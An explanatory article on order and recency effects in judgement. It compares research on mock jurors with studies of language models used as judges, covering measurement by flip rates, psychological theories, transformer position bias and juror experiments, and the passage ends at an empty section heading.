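# Order and recency effects in AI-assisted adjudication and review

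## What order effects are and how they are measured

An order effect is a change in a judgement caused only by the order in which the same information arrives. Suppose a man is on trial for burglary. Half of the file counts against him: a neighbour saw someone of his build at the back door, and police found a stolen watch in his flat. The other half counts in his favour: his phone was across town all evening, and his flatmate has a conviction for handling stolen goods. Two equally careful readers go through the whole file, but the one who reads about the watch last convicts, while the one who reads about the phone last acquits.

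Psychologists have studied for decades whether order affects the decisions of judges and mock jurors (research participants who decide an invented or simplified case as a juror would). The same question now arises about language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive, one small piece at a time. If the text ends with a request for a verdict, the model continues it with a verdict, and a model used this way is called a model judge. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the earlier turns of a conversation.

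In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o six shortened Polish criminal cases, structured much like the burglary file, and asked it to rate guilt from 1 to 10. When the model also had to give a rating halfway through, its final ratings averaged 4.24 when the exonerating half came last and 6.04 when the incriminating half came last. These averages fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, 5.5.

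### Terms that are easy to confuse

A recency effect occurs when the information presented last has the most influence on a judgment, and a primacy effect occurs when the information presented first does. The two burglary readers show recency. If each had stuck with the half they read first, they would have shown primacy. Both terms describe which position had the most influence, without explaining why.

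Anchoring is the shift of an estimate towards a number or verdict seen earlier, even one that comes with no evidence. When a prosecutor asks for eight years, for example, the sentence moves towards eight. Researchers test for anchoring by changing the number and keeping the order the same.

An interim judgement is a provisional verdict or rating that the judge gives before seeing all the evidence. It can act as an anchor that keeps the final verdict close to the first impression, or it can push the final verdict away from that impression. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, tested whether rating the first half of a case pushes the final rating further towards the second half. To separate this effect from the order effect, they varied both the order of the evidence and the number of ratings. Some readings put guilt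 first and some put innocence first, and within each order the reader rated the case either once, at the end, or twice. The order effect is the difference in final ratings between the two orders, and the effect of the interim judgement is the difference between rating once and rating twice in the same order.

A carry-over effect occurs when verdicts on earlier, unrelated items influence the verdict on the current one. For example, an official who has just granted four asylum claims in a row may view the fifth differently than they would have after other decisions, even though the file's contents are the same.

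In papers on models, "recency bias" also has a second meaning, unrelated to the order in which a model reads things. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) uses it for a preference for answers labelled as written in 2025 over answers labelled 1950. The study kept the two answers in place and swapped their date labels, whereas a test for order would swap the answers' positions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses the term for applying the newer version of a German statute to facts that an older version governs. A model could have either fault without giving more weight to what it read last.

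### What the order ought to do

The usual standard for calling an order effect an error is Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1. One item of evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, so it multiplies the odds by 4. A second item is half as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so it halves them. In that order, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and then fall to 2 to 1. In the reverse order, they fall to 1 to 2 and then rise to 2 to 1, so the probability of guilt is two thirds either way.

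After one item, the first reader puts guilt at 80% and the second at 33%, and each is right given what they have seen. Under Bayes' rule, they should disagree at this halfway point but agree at the end. Asking them for the halfway figure should not change their final estimates, since writing down a number adds no evidence about the burglary.

Pieces of evidence are seldom independent, so the weight of a single item can properly depend on its place in the sequence, but the total weight cannot. Suppose two witnesses compared notes before they talked to the police. The testimony of whichever witness goes first multiplies the odds by 4, and the other's testimony, which adds little, multiplies them by 1.5. The product is 6 in either order. Bessis and colleagues write this as P(A)P(B|A) = P(B)P(A|B).

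A fair test of order effects needs items that each make sense on their own. Some items make sense only after others. The rebuttal "the garage's own records contradict this" means little before the reader has seen the claim it answers. If someone reverses such a pair, the reader no longer has the same information in a usable form, so a changed verdict is weak evidence of an order effect.

The order in which evidence appears may itself be evidence. A receipt that surfaces only after the defence has seen the prosecution's file may deserve more suspicion than one produced on the day of the arrest. Wojciechowski and colleagues point out that one could always defend a judge as consistent by treating the order as one more fact to condition on. They call this move post hoc because it doesn't help predict when to expect recency, primacy or no order effect. Their criticism seems right when the move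 is used as a general justification. It is a good justification only where someone can say beforehand what the order indicates, and an order that an experimenter picked at random indicates nothing about guilt.

### Four settings

In the simplest setting, a model receives the facts of one case and the evidence or arguments for each side, then returns a verdict or a rating. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used fifteen appeals that had divided the judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland, and repeated a set of trials with the parties and their arguments reversed. This reversal changes both the order of the arguments and which party is called "the first party", so a bias towards one of the labels would look the same as an effect of what the model read last. Bessis and colleagues avoid this problem because their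 model rates a single defendant instead of choosing between two parties.

In the second setting, a model compares two answers and picks the better one or calls a tie. Developers use this format to rank and train models, and it also works for comparing two summaries or two pieces of code. The concern here is less about how evidence builds up than about the model favouring one position. The favoured position can also depend on the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed the source article either before or after the two summaries, and the judge usually favoured the summary next to the article. The same judge could therefore show primacy when the article came first and recency when it came last.

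Order effects can also arise in a long file or a long session with many items. Ten documents can be arranged in more than three million orders, so researchers vary the position of one document instead of testing every order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a probe that puts the same piece of evidence in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 of a ten-piece context and fills the other positions with identical neutral padding. A model unaffected by order would report the same probability all four times. Long sessions can also produce carry-over effects, because when a model works through fifty claims in one conversation, its first forty-nine verdicts can still be in the context window when it reaches the last.

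In the fourth setting, a person decides and the model advises. Order can affect the decision through both the sequence in which the model read the material and the point at which the person sees its advice. A benefits officer who reads the model's recommendation before the file starts with an anchor. An officer who reads the file first and notes a view has made an interim judgement, which may have its own effects. Bessis and colleagues think the key risk in this setting is that people will take a model's output as especially rational, and they see this as a greater risk than models formally replacing judges.

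### Flip rate and positional preference

A swap test gives a judge the same material twice, with the order reversed the second time, to see whether the verdict changes. It suits models very well, because a new session starts without any memory of the last one, but it suits people badly, because they may remember the material. When Wojciechowski and colleagues gave psychology students the same cases again after three weeks, with the names changed, many recognised them. Most work on people therefore compares the average verdicts of groups that saw different orders, and can't show which individuals would have changed their minds.

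Suppose a model judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders, which makes 200 judgements.

| Across the two orders, the judge chose | Pairs | Wins for the first slot | Wins for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same answer both times | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| whatever stood first, both times | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| whatever stood second, both times | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 90 |

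The flip rate is the share of swap tests in which the verdict changes with the order. Here it is 30 pairs in 100, or 30%. Positional preference is the judge's overall tendency to favour whatever stands first or last. Here the first slot wins 110 of 200 judgements, or 55%. This share can look harmless even when many verdicts flip, because flips towards the first slot and flips towards the second offset each other in the total. A first-slot share of 55% is compatible with any flip rate from 10% to 100%. In the trials of Suttle and Lillis, for example, one configuration of GPT-5-nano changed the winner in 57.8% of reversals, yet the party presented first won 51.3% of the time.

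Researchers can measure a flip rate without knowing the correct answers. As Zarei and colleagues observe, reversing two summaries cannot change which is better, so a verdict that flips is wrong in at least one of the two orders. In the table, at least 30 of the 200 judgements are therefore wrong. The flip rate doesn't show whether the other 170 are correct, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

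Measuring order effects requires a rule for pairs that produce a winner in one order and a tie in the other. Zarei and colleagues publish one figure without these pairs and one with them. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) counts them as inconsistent and assigns them to the slot that won. A judge can look much more consistent when these pairs are excluded than when they are counted as inconsistent.

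The same quantities have different names in different papers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which was early in using the swap test, reports "consistency" and lists bias towards the first and second slots in separate columns. "Position consistency" in Shi and colleagues is 100% minus the flip rate, so the judge in the table would score 70%. Their "preference fairness" measures the lean, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to +1 for one that always picks the second. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also lists a "conflict rate", which is the same as the flip rate.

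### The repeat baseline

A judge that ignores both answers and tosses a coin will flip on about half of its swapped pairs, even though order has no effect on it. The repeat baseline measures this kind of inconsistency by giving the judge exactly the same input again and counting how often the verdict changes. If the judge in the table changes its verdict on 5% of identical repeats, most of its 30% flip rate is due to order. If it changes its verdict on 28%, order may account for very little of the flip rate.

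Models sometimes give different verdicts on identical inputs, even with the "temperature", the setting that controls randomness in their output, at zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at that setting and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), one small coding model that judged software tests was far less stable, with a consistency rate of 50.36% on repeated runs, about the same as flipping a coin.

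Chance is equally likely to flip a verdict towards either slot, so a lopsided split is a sign of a real positional preference, given enough pairs. The table's split of 20 to 10 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fair coin tossed thirty times comes out at least that uneven about one time in ten.

The baseline has to be in the same units as the flip rate, and often it isn't. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports an average "flip rate" of 13.6%, but this is the share of repeated trials that differ from the majority verdict. If a judge gives the majority verdict 80% of the time, 20% of trials differ from it, while two trials picked at random disagree 32% of the time. A swap test compares two verdicts, so its baseline should be the rate at which two trials disagree. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first from trial to trial, so the 13.6% includes some order effect. Suttle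 and Lillis compare their reversals with repeats in which the model saw no arguments, which is a related task but not the same input.

A judge with a low repeat baseline can still be biased by position, since one that always picks the first slot will repeat itself perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts, the best of the judges in the study, but was also among the most biased by position.

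## Why order matters: theories of human and model judgement

A flip rate well above the repeat baseline shows that order changed some verdicts, but not why. Psychologists have several explanations for the effect in people, which differ on when to expect recency, primacy or no effect. Explanations for language models start from how the network passes information along a text. Both sets of theories use the terms "primacy" and "recency", but they overlap less than the shared terms suggest.

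### Adjusting a belief one item at a time

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model in 1992. In this model, a person starts from a current belief, shifts it in response to one new item, and uses the result as the starting point for the next item:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × s(xₖ)

Here Sₖ is the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is the strength of that item as the person sees it, from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). The weight wₖ produces the order effects because it depends on the belief held before the item. It is α × Sₖ₋₁ for an item against the hypothesis and β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for an item in favour, where α and β, each between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to unfavourable and favourable evidence.

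*INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes a contrast or surprise effect: the stronger a person's current belief, the further it falls after negative information and the less it rises after positive information.

In the burglary file, a reader starts at 0.5, and α and β are both 1. The stolen watch has a strength of 0.5 and the phone across town a strength of −0.5.

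| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, then phone | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| Phone, then watch | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong and opposite items would cancel out, so both readers would end at 0.5. Here, each reader instead ends on the side supported by the last item.

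The two final beliefs differ by 0.25, the product of the two strengths. With α and β at 1, the gap equals the product of the strengths for any pair of opposed items and any starting belief, so two items of strength 0.2 would leave a gap of only 0.04. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this pattern. Recency appeared when the evidence conflicted and was stronger when the conflicting items were further apart in value. It persisted even after training meant to help participants understand the task.

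When all the items point the same way, the formula gives no order effect. For example, an item in favour with strength 0.5 removes half of the remaining doubt, and one with strength 0.2 removes a fifth of it. Together they leave two fifths of the original doubt, whichever comes first.

Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, tested whether experience removes order effects. Forty students each played a ship's captain deciding whether an approaching plane was friendly. The two clues were whether the plane was on a commercial route and whether it answered a radio call by identifying itself as commercial. After fifty rounds with feedback, the students had learned most of the true frequencies. When the clues conflicted, the correct probability that the plane was friendly was 50%, yet the students still rated it as friendlier when the reassuring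 clue came last. They gave a rating after each clue, the condition under which the belief-adjustment model most firmly predicts recency.

Rating after each item favours recency because each rating becomes the anchor for the next. Evidence of guilt raises belief in guilt, so exonerating evidence that comes next lowers it by more, and no later item offsets the effect of the final one.

When people judge only once, at the end, the predicted order effect depends on the task. According to *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025), Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy in short, simple tasks, as happens when people anchor on the first items and adjust too little for the rest. They expected recency in complex tasks. Holding a whole case in mind is hard, so people update as they go, whether or not anyone asks them for a rating.

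A criminal trial is a complex task, so the model predicts recency in both conditions. But a researcher has to decide that a task is complex before seeing the results, because otherwise the model can fit either recency or primacy in the final judgement.

### Memory, stories and coherence

A simpler explanation for recency is that people remember late evidence better. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Costabile and Klein in which incriminating evidence led to more convictions when it came late in the trial, possibly in part because of how jurors recalled the important evidence. If memory is the whole explanation, recency should fade when jurors can reread the file and should be strongest in those who remember the early evidence worst.

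In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors build a causal narrative of what happened rather than keeping a running total. They then choose the verdict category, as the judge has defined it, that best fits the narrative. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, say a story is acceptable when it covers the evidence, is coherent and has no good rival. In the burglary case, "he broke in and kept the watch" covers the watch and the neighbour's sighting but not the phone. The flatmate's conviction supports a rival story, in which the flatmate brought the watch home, so a juror who can tell both stories should be less confident in either.

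Pennington and Hastie tested the idea in 1992 by giving mock jurors the same evidence in different arrangements. Some received it in story order, and others received it grouped by issue. Those who received it in story order reached stronger and more confident conclusions, favouring the side that most of the evidence supported. Pennington and Hastie argued that better memory for some items could not explain this. They also found that a piece of information counted for more when it completed a story.

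Rearranging evidence so that a story is easier or harder to build can produce an order effect, but neither primacy nor recency describes it. Qiao and Lagnado point out that this kind of rearrangement differs from swapping the prosecution's whole case with the defence's. If each side's case stays intact, a juror can build the same stories in either order, so the story model predicts little or no difference.

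According to theories of coherence-based reasoning, the emerging verdict also changes how people see the evidence. Engel and colleagues describe a network in which facts and possible conclusions support or inhibit one another. Influence runs in both directions, so an eyewitness makes guilt more plausible, which in turn makes the eyewitness seem more reliable. The network adjusts until it settles, and this can turn a small early advantage for one conclusion into a large one. Psychologists call the resulting change in how people rate the evidence a coherence shift.

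To detect such a shift, researchers need to know what people thought of the evidence before they had a verdict to fit it to. Engel and colleagues had participants rate inferences in everyday scenes, then rate the same inferences in a legal case. In one everyday scene, a witness was 99% confident of having seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague, and participants rated how strongly this suggested that the person had done so. In the legal case, a witness identified the defendant with high confidence.

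A result from Lagnado and Harvey (2008), which Wojciechowski and colleagues also review, is consistent with this account. When mock jurors learned that a later piece of evidence was unreliable, they also lost belief in an earlier piece, even if the two were unrelated. Someone adding up separate items would have no reason to discount the earlier piece. The effect depended on whether both pieces pointed the same way and on how close together the original and discrediting evidence appeared.

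The coherence account alone doesn't predict whether the first or the last evidence will have more influence. The first evidence may produce an interpretation that shapes how all later evidence is read, or the last evidence may get the most attention and shift the network towards the verdict it supports. Engel and colleagues describe both possibilities and expected that asking for an early leaning would favour primacy. Earlier work by Carlson and Russo supports that expectation, since people who had already formed a tentative verdict read new evidence as more consistent with it. The coherence account therefore predicts the shift in ratings of individual items towards the verdict better than it predicts which order helps the defendant.

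### When giving a judgement changes the belief

Unlike the accounts above, the quantum-probability account assumes that reporting a belief can change it. It borrows the rules for calculating probabilities from quantum mechanics, but not the physics. It treats some pairs of questions as "incompatible", meaning that a person can't hold definite answers to both at once, and settling one creates uncertainty about the other. In this account, a juror who is 65% inclined towards guilt and has to say "guilty" moves into a more definite state, and later evidence acts on that state instead of the original, less definite one.

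Wojciechowski and colleagues use this idea to predict that a rating given halfway through will push the final one further towards the later evidence. They call this effect the evaluation bias. Repeated questioning can also have the opposite effect. Yearsley and Pothos found in 2016 that the more often people gave intermediate judgements about a suspect, the less likely they were to abandon their initial belief.

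*A Comparison of the Belief-Adjustment Model and the Quantum Inference Model* (Trueblood and Busemeyer, 2010) treats the two theories as competing explanations of order effects. Both can fit the data from juror experiments with ordinary evidence, so those experiments do little to distinguish them. The theories differ more on extreme evidence, which the additive formula above has more trouble fitting.

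*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) offers a Bayesian alternative to the quantum account. It derives order effects from ordinary probability theory by assuming that a respondent already believes the two questions are correlated, and its model uses fewer parameters than the quantum one. An order effect alone is therefore weak support for the quantum account. The effect of the interim judgement is a more specific test.

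### How position enters a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then updates these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, weighting some more than others. A causal mask limits attention to the token itself and the tokens before it. The model produces its verdict from the list for the last token.

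Suppose a text has three tokens, and each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, a third of the last token's information comes from each position. The second token now also contains information from the first, so in the next layer the last token receives the first token's information both directly and through the second. The first token's share rises to 61%, and after a third layer it is 79%.

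Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this for networks that consist only of attention. As layers accumulate, the first token's share approaches 100%, whatever the text is about. Real models don't behave this way. What the proof leaves out is the residual connection, which adds each token's old list of numbers to the result of the attention step, so that a token keeps part of what it already held. If half of each update in the example comes from the old list, the shares look different:

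| Share of influence on the last token after two layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Half attention, half residual connection | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The second row is U-shaped, with the middle token contributing least. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derives this shape for long texts and deep networks, using the same assumption of equal attention. In an untrained 24-layer network with random weights, predicted and measured influence across positions had a rank correlation of 0.99. The U-shape can therefore exist before training.

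In Chowdhury's formula, however, the peak in influence at the end applies only to the last token. Among all the other tokens, earlier ones have more influence. A prompt that asks for a verdict usually ends with the question or an instruction, so the last token isn't evidence. These features of the untrained network would therefore favour the first half of a case file over the second, so a recency effect between two arguments needs some further cause.

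Position encoding is one possible cause of order effects in models. Attention compares tokens by their content, so designers add a signal for each token's position. A decay mask lowers the attention score between two tokens by an amount that grows with the distance between them. RoPE rotates the lists of numbers that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, which under certain conditions also favours nearby tokens, though less strongly. Within one layer, a decay mask gives recent tokens the most weight, but across many layers the causal mask shifts weight towards earlier tokens.

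Wu and colleagues calculate where the two forces balance. With t layers and a penalty of m per token, influence peaks about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back. For 24 layers and a penalty of 0.5, that is 37 tokens. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 moves the peak to about 228 tokens back. Adding layers also moves it towards the beginning.

Training data can strengthen these tendencies or create new ones. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the right label among eight labelled items. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position in the training sequences, the networks showed no U-shape. When it was always first or last, networks with a position encoding became better at both ends than in the middle, while a network with only a causal mask became biased towards the first position but not the last. Training on texts that tend to put the deciding point at the end could likewise bias a model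 towards the end, although this experiment used artificial data, not legal or argumentative prose.

Chowdhury finds a U-shape before training, while Wu and colleagues find one only after biased training. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different networks and measured different things. Wu and colleagues left out residual connections and counted correct answers. Chowdhury included residual connections and measured how much the output would respond to a small change at each position, which the paper notes is not a direct measure of how well a model retrieves information. Chowdhury also finds that RoPE makes no difference in an untrained network, where the lists that attention compares are still random, so RoPE could still matter after training.

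Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest check on trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They estimated how strongly each layer relies on attention and how strongly on its residual connection, and compared the predicted influence of each position with its measured influence in 30 combinations of models and datasets. Their method cut the average mismatch from 0.62 under the attention-only theory to 0.09, on a scale that reflects how much influence is misplaced and how far. The influence profiles were broad and often U-shaped. Chowdhury compared one small network before and after training and found that the overall shape survived, while the peak at the end spread backwards from the last token. Training also added sharp spikes at the boundaries between documents, and each stretch between boundaries had a smaller U of its own. In a case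 file of many documents, an item's place within its own document could therefore matter as well as the document's place in the file.

*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) gives counterexamples showing that none of this makes a U-shape inevitable. If an attention layer has a causal mask but passes on no information, the first token gains no advantage. Two pathways can also each be strongest at both ends of the text but have opposite effects that cancel there, leaving only the middle with any influence.

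Differences in influence by position do not explain every order effect. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that earlier verdicts in a conversation shifted later ones by the same amount regardless of their position, which a U-shaped curve would not predict.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The simplest explanation of recency in people is that they remember late evidence better. A juror who hears the defence last, for example, may have forgotten details of the prosecution's case. This explanation doesn't apply to most experiments with models, because the model has all the evidence in its context window when it answers, and its last token can draw directly on every word. Early evidence may still have less influence, but not because time has passed, since a week's pause between the two arguments would change nothing. Something like forgetting occurs only if the material exceeds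 the context window or the software around the model replaces earlier text with a summary.

The causal mask also creates an asymmetry that people don't have. A juror who hears about the phone can go back and reconsider the watch. A transformer processes the tokens describing the watch without any information about a phone mentioned later, but it can use the watch when it processes the phone. The model can still bring the two together at the end, or in reasoning it writes out before its verdict. But a single pass through the evidence doesn't allow the two-way influence that Engel and colleagues describe in coherence-based reasoning.

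Interim judgements also work differently in people and models. Stating a view may change a juror's state of mind in a way that no experimenter can undo. A model's interim rating adds a few tokens to the context window but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can affect the final verdict only through that text and any reasoning written with it. Any effect of the halfway ratings that Bessis and colleagues requested from GPT-4o may therefore resemble the human evaluation bias without having the same cause.

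### Predictions that experiments can test

Theories of human judgement make different predictions for experiments that vary both the order of the evidence and whether people give a rating halfway through. The belief-adjustment model predicts recency in a complex case with or without the halfway rating. If jurors who wait until the end to rate build stories instead, recency should appear only when jurors rate as they go. An early leaning that becomes a fixed interpretation should move the result towards primacy, whereas the evaluation bias should strengthen recency.

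Alternating the two sides' evidence is another way to test these theories. Suppose a reader starts at 0.5 and updates after each of four items, two for guilt and two against, all of strength 0.5. In the belief-adjustment model, if one side's items all come before the other's, the reader's final belief differs by 0.56 depending on which side goes first. Alternating the items reduces the difference to 0.31. Under the story model, alternation should lower the reader's confidence if it breaks up both sides' narratives.

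Experiments with models can isolate causes in ways that are impossible with people. A researcher can delete a model's interim rating before showing it the second half of the evidence, or replace the rating with a different number. If the final verdict follows the substituted number, the model is responding to the text of the rating and not to the evidence that led to it. A researcher can also put neutral text between the last argument and the question to test whether recency depends on distance from the end. If it does, the last argument should lose some of its advantage as the neutral text gets longer. The added text should make little difference if recency comes from the contrast between the two arguments.

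## Experiments with mock jurors

Lawson (1968), in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, reviewed experiments on persuasion to see whether their results would apply in a courtroom. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, Lawson predicted with some confidence that jurors would be swayed by what they heard first. Most experiments have instead found a recency effect, in which jurors are swayed by what they heard last. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) lists eleven papers that found recency in legal decisions, one that found primacy and one that found both. This tally makes the field look more settled than it is, because it omits several experiments that found primacy and the studies it lists did not all vary the same thing.

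### A theft case in three orders

Engel and colleagues compared the orders most fully, in two online experiments with 221 and 332 people, mostly in their twenties. In the case they used, a building firm accuses an employee, Hans H., of taking 5,200 euros from its safe. Eight people could open the safe, and its timer recorded the last opening at 19:14. A technician is at least 99% certain that he saw Hans hurry out of the accounts office about a minute later, and Hans has an old conviction for an attempted break-in. In his favor, a manager saw him at a school event at 20:00, in clothes he had not worn at work, and the drive there takes at least 45 minutes.

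Participants read each item once and could not go back. Halfway through, about half of them had to say which verdict they were leaning towards. At the end, everyone gave a verdict under American instructions on reasonable doubt and estimated the probability that Hans was guilty.

The first experiment compared two orders, one with all the incriminating evidence first and one that roughly alternated between the sides. The published conviction rates, quoted by Temple Law School, were 32% with the incriminating evidence first and 40% with the alternating order. A gap that large would turn up about one time in five even if order made no difference. Estimates of guilt differed more clearly and were 7 to 12 points lower with the incriminating evidence first. In both orders the same exonerating item followed all the incriminating evidence, so the last item cannot explain the gap. The orders differed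 in how much exonerating evidence came together near the end.

The second experiment added an order with the exonerating evidence first. The table gives results from the researchers' fitted models. The conviction rates for participants who were not asked which way they were leaning were calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| | Incriminating first | Alternating | Exonerating first |
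|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards guilt halfway | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| Convicted at the end, after stating a leaning | 33% | 45% | 58% |
| Convicted at the end, no leaning requested | 28% | 41% | 55% |
| Average estimate of guilt, after stating a leaning | 53% | 60% | 64% |

The group most inclined to convict midway through was the least inclined at the end. A difference in verdicts as large as the one between the two extreme orders would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 times. The evidence that the alternating order differs from either extreme is weaker.

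Asking participants for a leaning made little difference. The gap between the extreme orders was 25 points among those who stated one and 27 points among those who did not. This is evidence against both early commitment and the evaluation bias as explanations, and it fits the belief-adjustment model better.

Engel and colleagues conclude that people who state a view on half the evidence later correct for the bias. "Correct" seems the wrong word, because a correction would have brought the three groups level, and these groups moved past one another. Participants who leaned towards guilt gave final estimates 24 points higher than others who had read the evidence in the same order. This difference does not show that stating the leaning had any effect, because anyone who finds the technician convincing is likely both to lean towards guilt and to finish there. Comparing people who were asked for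 a view midway with people who were not is a better test, because the researchers assigned them at random.

The experiments also showed coherence shifts, in which participants' ratings of the evidence moved towards their own verdict by 4% to 5% of the scale. The shifts were about the same size in every order. The published version, *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* (Engel, Timme and Glöckner, 2020), reports that they did not account for the order effect and suggests that coherence theories may have to give recency more weight.

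The preprint argues for the German rule, which gives the defendant the last word, over the American one, which lets the prosecution reply. That argument depends on wrongful convictions being worse than wrongful acquittals, not on accuracy. The researchers had built the case so that the evidence, combined by Bayes' rule, made Hans guilty with a probability above 99.9%, so by that measure the order that helped him most also produced the most mistakes.

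### Ratings that move without the verdict

Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2022), in *Law and order effects*, expected primacy, reasoning that people who have formed a view find contrary evidence uncomfortable and play it down. In their study, 407 law students read about a taxi driver shot dead in his car and a man police had arrested while he was running nearby. The students then read four items of evidence: an eyewitness account, a hair, shoeprints and camera footage. Each item had an incriminating and an exonerating version, and the items' strength ratings in pretests were within ten points of one another on a 100-point scale. The students rated the likelihood of guilt before the first item, after two items and after all four.

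When the incriminating pair came first, the average rating rose to 71 and then fell to 42. When the exonerating pair came first, it fell to 27 and then rose to 53. The final difference of 10 points is a recency effect, the opposite of the prediction. The students did not seem to notice it, since they rated the last items as no more important than the earlier ones.

Two further groups read incriminating and exonerating items alternately. The researchers pooled these groups for their main tests, which hides a difference between them. Students whose last item was exonerating finished at 43, and those whose last item was incriminating finished at 55. With about 68 students per group, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The belief-adjustment model predicts a smaller order effect when evidence alternates. These results show no such reduction, although groups of this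 size could miss a moderate one. Alternating the evidence may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it looks, because one side still goes last.

Convictions, unlike ratings, showed no reliable difference between the orders. Maegherman and colleagues take this as a sign that the practical consequences of recency may be limited. It is at least as plausible that order also affects verdicts but the experiment was unlikely to detect it. Average ratings of 42 and 53 are both far below what most people would call proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a shift of that size moves few students past the threshold for conviction. A yes-or-no answer also records less information than a rating, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The first theft experiment likewise found a clear effect on estimates and an uncertain one on verdicts, and the larger second experiment then found an effect on both.

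By contrast, Costabile and Klein (2005) found a recency effect in convictions, their main measure. As Qiao and Lagnado describe the experiment, either the first or the last witness gave the critical evidence. Costabile and Klein suggest that jurors put off weighing the evidence until someone asks for a verdict, and then rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. If so, interim judgements should weaken recency by making jurors weigh the early evidence while it is fresh. Maegherman and colleagues offer this as one reason why order had no effect on convictions among their students, who had to decide three times. The belief-adjustment model implies that interim judgements should instead strengthen recency.

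### The experiments that found primacy

The best-known exception is a study by Donald Pennington (not the Nancy Pennington of the story model). In *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), he tested the claim by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker that recency pervades criminal trials. He argued that earlier experiments had not simulated courtroom procedure well enough, so he kept the structure of a criminal trial and changed the order of the witnesses and of their testimony. Mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses, and the strongest parts of their testimony, came first.

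The claim he was testing rested on work such as an experiment by Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972). They varied which side went first and whether each side presented its weak arguments before its strong ones or the reverse. According to Engel and colleagues, three of the four conditions showed a significant recency effect.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Walker and his colleagues varied which side presented its case first, while Pennington kept the order of the sides fixed and varied where strong and weak material appeared. In the same trial, a prosecutor could benefit from calling the best witness first and still be at a disadvantage because the defence presents its case afterwards.

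Stone (1969) is harder to reconcile with the theft experiments, because he did change which side went first. His mock jurors read one side's case and marked a tentative verdict, then read the other side's case and marked another, and he found clear primacy. The theft experiments also asked for a tentative verdict after one side's evidence, yet they produced recency. One difference is that Stone's jurors heard a forceful closing plea from the prosecution after their second tentative verdict. He used the same plea in both orders, but it came between the last evidence and the decision.

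Some reported order effects may depend more on content than on position. Insko (1962) gave mock jurors opposing statements that either answered the other side's evidence or ignored it. In Engel and colleagues' summary, recency appeared when a one-sided statement came first and one that answered the opposing evidence came second. Primacy appeared in the reverse order, provided the jurors already knew that the facts were in dispute. In both cases, the side that answered the other's evidence had the advantage.

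Wells, Wrightsman and Miene (1985) found more acquittals when the defence made its opening statement early, especially before the prosecution's. Lawyers use opening statements to tell jurors what to look for in later testimony, so an earlier statement can affect how jurors understand more of the witnesses. The advantage of an early opening statement is therefore compatible with a recency effect among the items of evidence themselves.

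### Why the results disagree

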